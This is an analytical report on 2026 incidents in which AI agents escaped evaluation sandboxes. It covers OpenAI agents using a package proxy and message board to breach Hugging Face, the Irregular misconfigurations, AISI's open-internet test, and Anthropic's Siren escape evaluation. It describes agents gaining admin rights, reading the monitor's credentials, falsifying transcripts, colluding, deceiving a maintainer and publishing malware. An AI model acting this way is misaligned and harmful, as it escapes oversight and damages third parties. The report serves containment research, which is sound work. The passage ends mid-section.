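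By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the proxy, partly by using information in the notes. OpenAI's table lists agents reaching arbitrary outside hosts on 26 May in one entry, but dates the first such connection to 4 June in another. Around the time agents first reached the internet, a team inside OpenAI noticed both the notes and some forbidden internet use, six weeks before the evaluation that led to the break-in.

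On 11 June, OpenAI began training a new experimental model designed to be highly persistent. This date comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which gives a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The model had access to Artifactory during training, and so to the messages that earlier agents had left.

The clearest missed chance came on 27 June, the day after agents in an ExploitGym evaluation had made themselves administrators of the proxy. A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the proxy to exchange messages and move around the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

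The agents kept their administrator rights for another week, until they overloaded the proxy, which went down late on 4 July. Monitoring systems raised an alert the next day, and the staff who investigated found that agents had taken control of the proxy. OpenAI took it offline that same day. Staff had already seen part of the loss of containment, but they responded faster to the outage, a kind of failure that every operations team watches for.

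OpenAI brought a rebuilt proxy online early on 6 July. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the functions it knew agents had misused, and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt proxy came online, an agent reached a public website. The agents had found a different flaw. The repair had addressed the known weakness, but the proxy still sat between the sandboxes and the internet.

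The rebuild also left the model unchanged, so agents could rediscover the idea of a message board even though OpenAI had erased the old messages. The agents that set up a new board on 8 July ran on a model that had trained while the earlier board and the earlier internet access existed. OpenAI later found that, in one of the training runs behind that model, agents probed the surrounding infrastructure more often as training went on, and some earned reward by doing so. The agent that started the busiest board in July seems to have come up with the idea on its own, since Wijk and colleagues found that it did not know of another board that had been running for about five hours.

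Once outside, agents gained control of an application that a customer was running on Modal's cloud computing platform. They did not breach the platform itself. The application gave them a computer on the open internet, which was more flexible than sending requests through the proxy. If OpenAI had closed the proxy at this point, the agents in its sandboxes would probably have lost contact with that computer, but any programs already running on it could have continued.

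On 10 July, an agent found exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the other agents. Agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face machine on the afternoon of 11 July, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's servers. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible for the break-in when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. At 12:03 on 19 July, an alert flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with the proxy. Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, 54 days after agents had first reached the internet through the proxy. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked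 two in response to the break-in.

### Exit, shared storage and keys in one server

The proxy provided a path to the internet, served as a store shared by all the runs, and held privileged credentials. A designer could have given these three jobs to separate machines.

An episode on 9 July shows specifically how the proxy served as an exit. An agent had taken control of the virtual machine beneath its sandbox, so the container no longer restricted it. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked its attempt to connect directly to the internet, but it then got out through the proxy. As the theory of transitive reach predicts, the agent escaped through the permitted exception to a default-deny rule that otherwise held.

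Agents used the proxy as shared storage, which turned their separate attempts into a joint one. They could write messages there using only the permissions needed to install packages. They shared credentials, working methods and files, so one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds. Agents also handed over unfinished work. The agent that founded the main board had a limited budget, so it sent its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments that agents gave one another while it was active.

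Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached goals that even a very long-running agent could not have reached alone. Some of its experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task in order to learn something useful to the others. But agents also duplicated work and got into conflicts, and in the period under study they never achieved their main aim, a general way to fool the test's grader.

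The proxy's credentials contributed most to the harm inside OpenAI. Whoever administers a package proxy controls what every sandbox downloads, and this proxy's accounts also gave access to other parts of the research network. On 19 July, between the alert and the order to stop, agents took over the machine running the proxy, then gained administrator control of the cluster and read 956 entries in a store of secrets. Those entries included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, so the tool was not independent of the agents it monitored.

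The first compromise also exposed evaluations that had not yet begun, because earlier agents had left key material in a readable part of the proxy's storage. In a separate evaluation on 19 July, agents running on a different model from the agents that had broken into Hugging Face found this material and used it to gain administrator access again.

The agents did not need administrator rights over the rebuilt proxy to attack Hugging Face. They were on the internet on 8 July and inside Hugging Face on 11 July, but did not regain those rights until 13 July. Tighter protection of the proxy's keys would have limited the damage to OpenAI but not prevented the damage to Hugging Face. Separate storage for each run would have slowed the agents, perhaps by a great deal, but each would still have had a way out. Of the proxy's three jobs, only providing that exit was essential to the break-in. OpenAI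 has since removed Artifactory from this environment.

### How many agents took part

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs that began on 7 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. Fifty-three agents posted within three hours of the first message. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

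Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and were still active, more than 90% joined in. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and many joined anyway on the grounds that it would help the group. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the persistent internal model, which OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, but with some of its safeguards switched off.

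The proxy's storage was full of signs of misuse. The part that held the main board contained about 20 million files and folders, of which about 1.2 million belonged to the board. The investigators sampled the rest and judged that less than 5% looked like it came from ordinary package installation. Such a ratio should be easy to detect for anyone who checks what a package proxy is storing.

By OpenAI's count, agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face production machines that process datasets, and they downloaded four private code repositories. According to a summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents also accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym.

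Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. About 44% of the recorded actions took place on Saturday 11 July. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that attacks at this speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Agents can test more paths and replace failed ones sooner, and they leave defenders with more evidence to read.

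### Tasks that nobody could solve

Few of the agents launched in July reached the message board, and most of those that did had been given tasks that no model has ever answered correctly in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks account for 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, or 22%, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

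Some of these tasks are probably impossible. Each one asks the agent to attack a program through a specified weakness, and it is not always clear in advance whether that weakness can be used. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. That is more than OpenAI's 22%, perhaps because an agent can sometimes get a correct answer by an unintended route.

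An impossible task can lead an agent to the package proxy. When the intended method fails, the agent looks for other material, such as a different version of the program or a published solution, and the proxy is one of the few places it can look. Agents with solvable tasks finish and stop. OpenAI also found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its sandbox and join the board. It had given some agents far larger budgets than its customers can buy.

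The 93% figure does not prove that fixing the tasks would have prevented the incident. Unsolved tasks are also the hardest and keep agents running longest, so the effects of impossibility, difficulty and time are hard to separate. A test of dangerous capabilities needs some tasks that current models cannot solve, so that evaluators can tell when a better model arrives. But removing tasks that are known to be broken takes little work, and it would eliminate one common reason for agents to start looking for a way around the rules.

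OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, a persistent model, and messages that drew other agents away from their assignments. The combination looks less rare in OpenAI's own chronology. Agents facing blocked tasks misused the same proxy in May, in training runs unrelated to cybersecurity, and again in a June evaluation. In July they took only two days to get past the rebuilt version. The scale in July was new, but the basic pattern was the same.

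OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. If that result holds up, the same model behind the same proxy could be far less risky with those instructions and software. Relying on instructions to protect a network route would still be unwise, because even a rare behaviour will turn up among tens of thousands of agents.

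### Where the accounts differ

The three main accounts agree on the outline, but their authors had very different views of the events.

| | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Operator of the sandboxes | Victim | Outside investigators at OpenAI's offices |
| Period | 20 April to late July | 9 to 13 July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all data from 7 July on |
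| Main evidence | Internal logs and records of model runs | About 17,600 recovered actions | The message board and about 1,300 transcripts |
| Main limitation | It is judging its own conduct | No view inside OpenAI's sandboxes | OpenAI set the scope and could redact |

Hugging Face's timeline, as excerpted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes one autonomous agent driven by several OpenAI models, but the message board shows hundreds of agents with separate tasks, which divided up the work as they went. Hugging Face had reconstructed the actions from logs on the outside computer that the agents used as a base, so it saw many agents' commands coming from one place. Its count of 17,600 can't be checked against the investigators' 70,000, because the first counts actions and the second counts messages.

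OpenAI and the investigators disagree more sharply about motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while the investigators think they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a general way to produce the expected answers, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and assumed the grader would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers for full marks about two days before they attacked Hugging Face. The investigators' explanation fits the sequence better, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. On either account, the agents wanted information from outside, and they could get it through the proxy.

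The accounts are also hard to reconcile on whether the records are complete. OpenAI says that it saw attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues reviewed transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. Both statements can be true if the graders' logs differ from those transcripts, but neither party explains this. The investigators found only falsified entries that were obvious tests, and could not rule out subtler ones.

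The investigators also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they warn that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it described. Hugging Face also used a language model to reconstruct events from its logs.

### Gaps in the public record

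OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but does not say whether they checked its description of the network. The agreement between OpenAI and the investigators covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour and excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the extent of the compromise. OpenAI is therefore the only public source for the facts that matter most to network design, such as the refused connection on 9 July. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild of 6 July, so OpenAI is also the only source for the events of April, May and most of June.

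Opinions differ on how much the terms of access matter. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI was forthcoming, that they took no payment, and that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. They also admit they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version posted to the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents.

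A fuller inquiry would also have to establish what caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks such an inquiry should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. The inquiry could take weeks or months.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, and by early that morning all eleven agents the investigators had identified as the main coordinators were gone. The investigators suspect that some outside process shut them down, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face removed the remaining agents a day later. It is therefore impossible to say how far the attack would have gone if the coordinators had kept running, or how much any deliberate control helped to end it.

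Even a complete record would describe only one environment. It could show that a package proxy can fail as a boundary and defeat containment even when the firewall works as intended. It would not be enough to estimate a failure rate, because nobody has counted the sandboxes with a similar proxy that agents tested and failed to leave, or those that agents left without anyone noticing. The transcripts can't be used to estimate the rate either, because OpenAI selected them by searching for agents that had used the board or shown signs of the intrusion.

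One case also cannot separate causes that were all present together. The agents had broken tasks, long budgets, a persistent model, reduced safeguards, shared storage and a proxy with internet access, and no comparable run lacked just one of these. The rebuild of 6 July comes closest to an experiment, because OpenAI repaired the proxy and left most other things unchanged. But the repaired proxy could still connect to arbitrary outside hosts, so the agents never faced the arrangement recommended in theory, in which an independent firewall limits the proxy to the package registries.

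## Other 2026 incidents, and whether better configuration would have been enough

Between late July and October 2026, several AI companies and the UK's AISI disclosed or confirmed that AI agents had acted on real outside systems during tests or training. A network boundary failed in most of these cases, but usually not for the same reason as in OpenAI's July case, where agents got out through a package proxy. Some agents had internet access that nobody running the test knew about, while testers had deliberately given it to others. Comparing which network route existed in each case, and whether its owners knew of it, helps show what the cases imply about single-egress designs.

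### Internet connections that nobody had noticed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed its records of 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In six of the runs, Claude reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. All six involved an environment from Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers.

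The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player has to break into another machine and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were online, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. Anthropic attributes this in one passage to a misconfiguration and in another to a misunderstanding between the two companies. These causes need different fixes. An engineer can find a wrong setting by trying to contact an outside address from inside the sandbox, but if two companies misunderstand each other, each may assume the other has run that check.

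The most serious harm came from four runs with Claude Opus 4.7. The exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude got into that company's systems, including a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on PyPI. The software stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude went on to enter more of that company's infrastructure. In a third exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application.

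The connection went unnoticed for about three months, from the earliest incidents in April until Anthropic began its review on 23 July. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account had not detected the activity either. Anthropic does not say how many of the reviewed runs had an open connection, so six runs in 141,006 (about one in 23,500) is not the rate at which Claude misuses one.

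Three other developers had similar incidents in tests with Irregular. In an August post, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models broke into a real website after a misconfiguration left Irregular's environment online. The name of a fictional target had again matched a real domain. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data.

The other two cases appear in press reports that Willison (2026) collects. Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems, and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into the systems of three companies during an Irregular test in May. Google had known since July, and said it had seen no need to disclose this publicly because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the company was real.

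These four competing developers run separate security teams, but all of them depended on one supplier to keep their tests offline, which is an industry-wide common-cause weakness. There were at most eight victims, and possibly fewer, because the website in OpenAI's case may be the one that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked. Anthropic says that outside partners give it more varied tests and an independent view of its models. But containment isn't independent if every developer hires the same partner and none of them checks the partner's network.

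### A test with the internet switched on

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted exercises on two cyber ranges. AISI knew exactly what network access its agents had. It had given them open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. In the most serious sequence, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project and to deceive a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says that some actions had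 a limited effect.

The agents did all of this with the access AISI had given them, and no sandbox failed. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and the institute saw no attempt to break out. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reported that the agents had stayed within AISI's sandboxes.

According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Agents in the July case had faced tasks that were probably impossible, and AISI thinks such tasks push models towards breaking the rules. But some agents exceeded their scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

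Agents in separate sandboxes also used the public internet as a shared store, as agents had used OpenAI's package proxy. One agent left messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's model had left in public. Separating sandboxes does little if they can all write to the same website.

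AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and the institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, since nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI has promised to monitor future evaluations as they run and to give its cyber ranges the finer network controls that all its other evaluations already had.

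A route restricted to tool downloads would have met much of the need AISI describes. It would probably have blocked most of the 19 actions, which depended on outside accounts and ordinary websites. A package proxy can be a single point of failure and still be much safer than open access.

### Permitted routes that carried too much

Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed later resemble the July case more closely, because in each the company knew about the route and had tried to restrict it.

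In May and June, OpenAI agents took part in what appears to have been a web research exercise. OpenAI intended their access for reading. According to Willison, the agents found they could edit public wikis, websites that any visitor can change, and exchanged thousands of messages there over several weeks. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* says that researchers found related visits from internet addresses associated with OpenAI. The administrator of a German wiki was deleting the agents' pages by 19 June. OpenAI confirmed the case in September, only after the news agency Reuters reported it, as Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune.

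The other case involves DNS lookups. The cryptographer Matthew Green mentions in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after catching an agent that had used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. A September 2026 Press Trust of India report on the pause dates the event to 20 September and says that the agent had got past OpenAI's DNS filtering.

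Designers can easily overlook DNS as an egress route. If a sandbox's DNS server forwards queries to outside servers, the sandbox has a route out through it, even if the allowlist contains only a package proxy. A design that appears to have one egress route may therefore have two, and an agent can escape through whichever is weaker. Some of the METR networks described earlier avoid this by answering outside lookups with placeholder addresses.

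More cases came to light in early October. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found in its records that OpenAI agents had edited pages, tried and failed to misuse a note-taking tool, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a database. Willison guesses that the same agents, or a similar group, were behind the wiki case, because the first edits on the two sites came a day apart. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website, and that the department processed none of them. At an Australian parliamentary hearing, an OpenAI executive said that after a breach involving Medicare, the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately if a model uses the internet in a forbidden way.

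Public forms and wikis are designed to accept input. An agent allowed to browse can therefore often change other people's sites too, unless something outside the sandbox checks what each request will do.

### Four kinds of failure

The table leaves out the visa and Medicare cases because their network route is unclear, and the Wikimedia case because it probably belongs with the German wiki.

| Case | Intended access | Actual access | Who was affected | How it came to light |
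|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with Irregular, from April | None | Open internet | Three organisations, and others that ran one package | Anthropic's review of its own records |
| OpenAI with Irregular | None | Open internet | One website | Irregular told OpenAI |
| Meta with Irregular | None | Internet access | One company | Press report, which Meta confirmed |
| Google with Irregular, May | Simulated targets only | Real companies' systems | Three companies | Press inquiry, about two months after Google knew |
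| AISI, 25–28 July | Open internet | Open internet | GitHub users and an open-source project | AISI's security monitoring |
| OpenAI wiki case, May–June | Reading the web | Reading and writing | People who run public wikis | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Filtered name lookups | Contact with an outside chatbot | The chatbot service | OpenAI caught the agent |

A flawed permitted route is one the operator provides on purpose, but a weakness in the software controlling it lets an agent go further than intended. OpenAI's package proxy in July is the clearest example, and the name-lookup case of 20 September is probably another. Both support the argument that a permitted route concentrates risk, because the agent got out without any other part of the boundary having to fail. The September case would be weaker evidence if the filter merely had the wrong rules, because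 correcting them would then have been enough to prevent it.

A misconfigured boundary has rules that allow more than the operator intended, even if the software enforces them perfectly. The wiki case seems to fit this description. It partly supports the single-route argument, since the way out was again a permitted route. It also shows a limit to the usual remedy of adding a second control. If two independent controls have the same mistaken rule about what counts as reading, both will let the same request through.

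An unnoticed route can arise from a wrong setting, as it apparently did at Irregular, or from something that nobody thought to count, such as name lookup. The Irregular cases support the point that every additional route raises the chance of an escape, particularly if it is missing from the network diagram. They give little support to the related single-route argument. The machines had a direct connection, so the models had no proxy to get past, and even a perfect proxy would have made no difference.

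Deliberately giving agents open access, as AISI did in its test, is a decision to accept a risk, and it can turn out badly. AISI says it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The test is not evidence about single permitted routes, because the agents could go anywhere.

Known mistakes and deliberate choices therefore account for more of the cases than flawed routes do. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, also finds that most of the year's incidents involved access that somebody had granted, on purpose or by accident. But these counts are a poor guide to relative risk, because four of the cases share one supplier and only cases that somebody noticed could be counted. An open connection is also easier to find in a retrospective search than a subtle misuse of a permitted service.

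### The case for blaming configuration

Many practitioners think the testers simply built poor sandboxes. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted in Willison (2026), believes a freely available model from 2025 could have carried out an escape like the July one with suitable tools. In his words, "This is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes." Willison was most surprised that AISI's test had no network sandboxing. Given that and the missing safety filters, he found the outcome entirely predictable.

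Alderson, who writes about software on his own website, faults OpenAI for assuming that blocking one type of web request would stop agents from writing to the internet, and for putting a very broad cloud-storage address on an allowlist. He finds it hard to see why anyone would expect those measures to contain capable agents, though he acknowledges that OpenAI may still explain them.

Green also offers some support for this side. He points out that when OpenAI rebuilt its package proxy in July, the company left unpatched an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. An update was available, and installing it would have been routine security work.

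A more radical version of the argument is that the package proxy should not have been there. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's blog, often starts by asking why a given computer is connected to the internet at all. Many fixed tests have no good reason to be connected, but open-ended training does, because its agents need software that nobody can list in advance.

In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the head of Coder, a company that sells software for running development environments, argues that the July incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured sandbox, and that buyers need a way to tell good sandboxes from bad ones. He favours a scheme published in March 2026 that scores seven layers of protection, including the network, credentials and records of activity. Its strength scale runs from 0 (no enforcement) to 4 (a limit built into the structure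 of the system). A rule that the sandboxed program can ignore scores 1, and one that only an outside operator can change scores 2.

His company stands to gain if customers start comparing sandboxes, which is a reason to check his claim against cases but not to dismiss it. The scheme's network criterion is what the agent can communicate with. OpenAI's July sandbox might have scored well on that, since its firewall blocked a direct connection and the agent could contact only a service or two. A score based on direct contacts would miss what the agent could reach indirectly through those services, which is what mattered in July.

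The argument for better configuration is strong in the Irregular cases. Somebody could have tried to reach an outside address from each sandbox before the test began. Anthropic lists validating every internet path, live monitoring and closer reading of network logs among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. All of these take far less work than building a new kind of sandbox.

The argument is weaker for OpenAI's cases. In July, agents exploited flaws in the proxy that were not publicly known and that no proxy setting would have fixed. An independent firewall might still have limited the damage. By 20 September, OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its systems, and SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* notes that the company had moved research staff to security and delayed some of its work. An agent still got past a filter. Good configuration is evidently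 harder than some critics suggest, even for a rich company paying close attention.

No incident could count against the claim that a properly built sandbox would have held, because any sandbox that fails can be called improperly built afterwards. To test the claim, its supporters would have to specify the design in advance and let capable agents attack it.

### The case that sandboxing is not enough

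Sceptics argue that capable agents will eventually break out of almost any practical sandbox. They also make the separate claim that an agent can do harm with the access it has, without breaking out.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve, and adds that AI companies can no longer guarantee containment. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) relays a finding that an ordinary virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern agent with strong cyber skills. In most of the cases in the table, however, the agent did not have to defeat a working boundary. The evidence that agents can defeat one comes from OpenAI's own environment, in July and probably in September. Two failures at one company are enough to show that containment can't be guaranteed,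 but they don't show that every design will fail.

The evidence for the second claim is stronger. Agents did not escape AISI's virtual machines, but they still tried to deceive real people. CoSAI distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it has authority to do there, and a sandbox controls only the first. In CoSAI's example, a gym reservation agent's permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on.

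The output of a sandboxed agent can also do damage later. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the company's tool for running coding agents on a programmer's own computer, with network access off by default. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions are still possible because an agent can alter files that trusted software later uses outside the sandbox. The SC Media column reaches the same conclusion from seven case studies of coding tools by its author's research team, and argues that the boundary should cover every system that trusts or acts on an agent's output.

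Green says he is mostly assessing other people's arguments. In a passage that Willison quotes, he worries about worms, programs that spread by copying themselves between machines. He thinks email, shared documents or chat could carry instructions between personal AI assistants, much as the shared package cache did between agents in July. He adds that nobody has yet seen such a self-spreading attack outside a test. If one did appear, blocking the channel would be a poor defence, because these assistants need to read and send messages to do their job.

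The sceptics also have interests at stake. OpenAI, which sells trained models, recommends pairing a sandbox with training and alignment. Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which reflects better on its model than on its testing arrangements. Irregular is preparing a white paper on containment after its own environment was left open, and OpenAI plans to take part. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens finds the companies' accounts plausible but hard to verify from outside.

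How a model behaved after reaching the internet depended partly on which model it was. All four Opus 4.7 runs continued after the model recognised that its target was real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned itself back to believing that everything was simulated. Anthropic's internal research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, and Google says that Gemini did too, although both had already broken in.

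Anthropic cautions that its three incidents were not a controlled comparison. It later found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning and conceded that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Testers therefore cannot rely on knowing in advance which models will stop. AISI now advises evaluators to limit the scope of any misbehaviour beforehand, so that containment does not depend on how the model behaves.

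## Experiments and simulations on agents at a sandbox boundary

Researchers can build a sandbox with a known weakness, run many agents in it and change one condition at a time. Unlike incident reports, these experiments include the agents that come across an opening and ignore it, and can show whether a different model, or the same model with different instructions, behaves better.

In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested six of Anthropic's Claude models. Their evaluation, Siren, gives a model a routine job in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something useful outside it. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before releasing them.

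### How Siren works

Siren uses 26 sandboxes, from light separation to full virtual machines. Each has a configuration mistake or a publicly known flaw that Anthropic chose because it was easy to find, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026). The results therefore depend mostly on what a model chooses to do and little on its skill as an attacker. Each sandbox sits inside another that has no outside connection, so an agent that gets out can't touch a real system.

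The tasks are ordinary software and system maintenance, and some are impossible to finish from inside the sandbox. The item left outside, called a honeypot, is a file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service. Some of the text in the scenarios adds temptation, for example by asking the model to search thoroughly or stressing that the work is urgent, but none of it gives permission to leave. Anthropic had Claude write and test the wording, and AI judges rejected anything that seemed unrealistic or authorised the model to go outside. These elements combine into more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same ones.

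Siren has three measures:

- A model *reached outside* if it looked at, or tried to access, anything beyond the sandbox.
- It *used* the honeypot if it did something with what it found.
- Its use was *misaligned* if no reasonable reading of the scenario allowed it.

Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case of misaligned use, in which the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, having concluded that its task allows this. The researchers interpret such cases as a sign that the model prioritizes its task over security.

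Claude Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The four newer models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) did so in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, or roughly 10 to 27 scenarios each. They still reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios, so they misused what they found in at most about one in 13 of those cases.

Some press coverage confuses the two measures. The Russian-language article *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) presents the misuse rates as rates of attempted escape, which makes the newer models look far more cautious than they were. The higher figure is arguably more relevant for network designers, because once an agent has looked outside, the sandbox has already failed as a boundary, whatever the agent does next.

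Anthropic cannot fully explain the improvement. *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the company had added training that discourages models from crossing limits, both as examples of good behaviour and in some reinforcement learning tasks. O'Rahilly considers this a possible main reason, but the company says it doesn't account for all of the Mythos 5.2 result. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes a separate evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios that found a similar gap between the older and newer models. Mythos 5 used outside material 39% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

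### What changes in the instructions did

Because the scenarios are fixed, the researchers could change the instructions and rerun every scenario. The table shows each change's effect on how often models reached outside the sandbox.

| Change | Effect on reaching outside |
|---|---|
| Remove deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure | At most 6 percentage points |
| Remove text that grants broad authority or asks for a thorough search | 23–26 points lower in five of the six models |
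| Describe the sandbox and state six rules | 68–96% lower |
| Add a tool for reporting a flaw to the people who run the sandbox | 7–33 points lower |

The first two rows rest mainly on Faisal's account, although HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説* lists the same comparisons and also highlights the wording about search and authority. That effect is large. The newer models started at 21–32%, so a fall of 23 points or more removes most of their trips outside. Much of what Siren counts as reaching outside may therefore come from models that took "search everywhere" too literally. Urgency made little difference.

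The six rules include bans on reading the host machine's files outside the workspace, using credentials unrelated to the task, and sending data to destinations the operator has not approved. They also tell the model to stop and say so if it needs access it doesn't have. With the rules in place, the newer models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or less, but Mythos 5 still did so in almost a quarter. The rules cut every model's rate by at least 68%, so Mythos 5 must have reached outside in at least about 70% of scenarios without them.

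The reporting tool lets an agent report a flaw instead of exploiting it or abandoning the task. Anthropic tried a second tool that shows whether another model has already reported the flaw. With both tools, the newer models reached outside the sandbox in 1.1–10% of scenarios. In practice, operators could also use each report to find and close a hole.

Anthropic's last measure was a filter from Claude Code, its programming tool, that uses another model to check each command before it runs. When the researchers replayed the episodes of misaligned use, the filter blocked the first command aimed at the honeypot in 96–100% of cases. It will probably do worse on new episodes, because the researchers had tuned it on these. The test also covered only shell commands, and some of Claude Code's other tools, including its file readers, bypass the filter.

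With the rules, the reporting tool and the filter together, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. But two models' completion rates fell by about nine percentage points on tasks that an agent could finish without leaving the sandbox, a considerable drawback in an evaluation meant to measure what a model can do.

Faisal concludes that clear rules "do more than any wall". Siren can't support that comparison, because Anthropic put a hole in every sandbox in the study. Anthropic says operators must still configure and patch the sandbox.

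### Whether the models suspected a test

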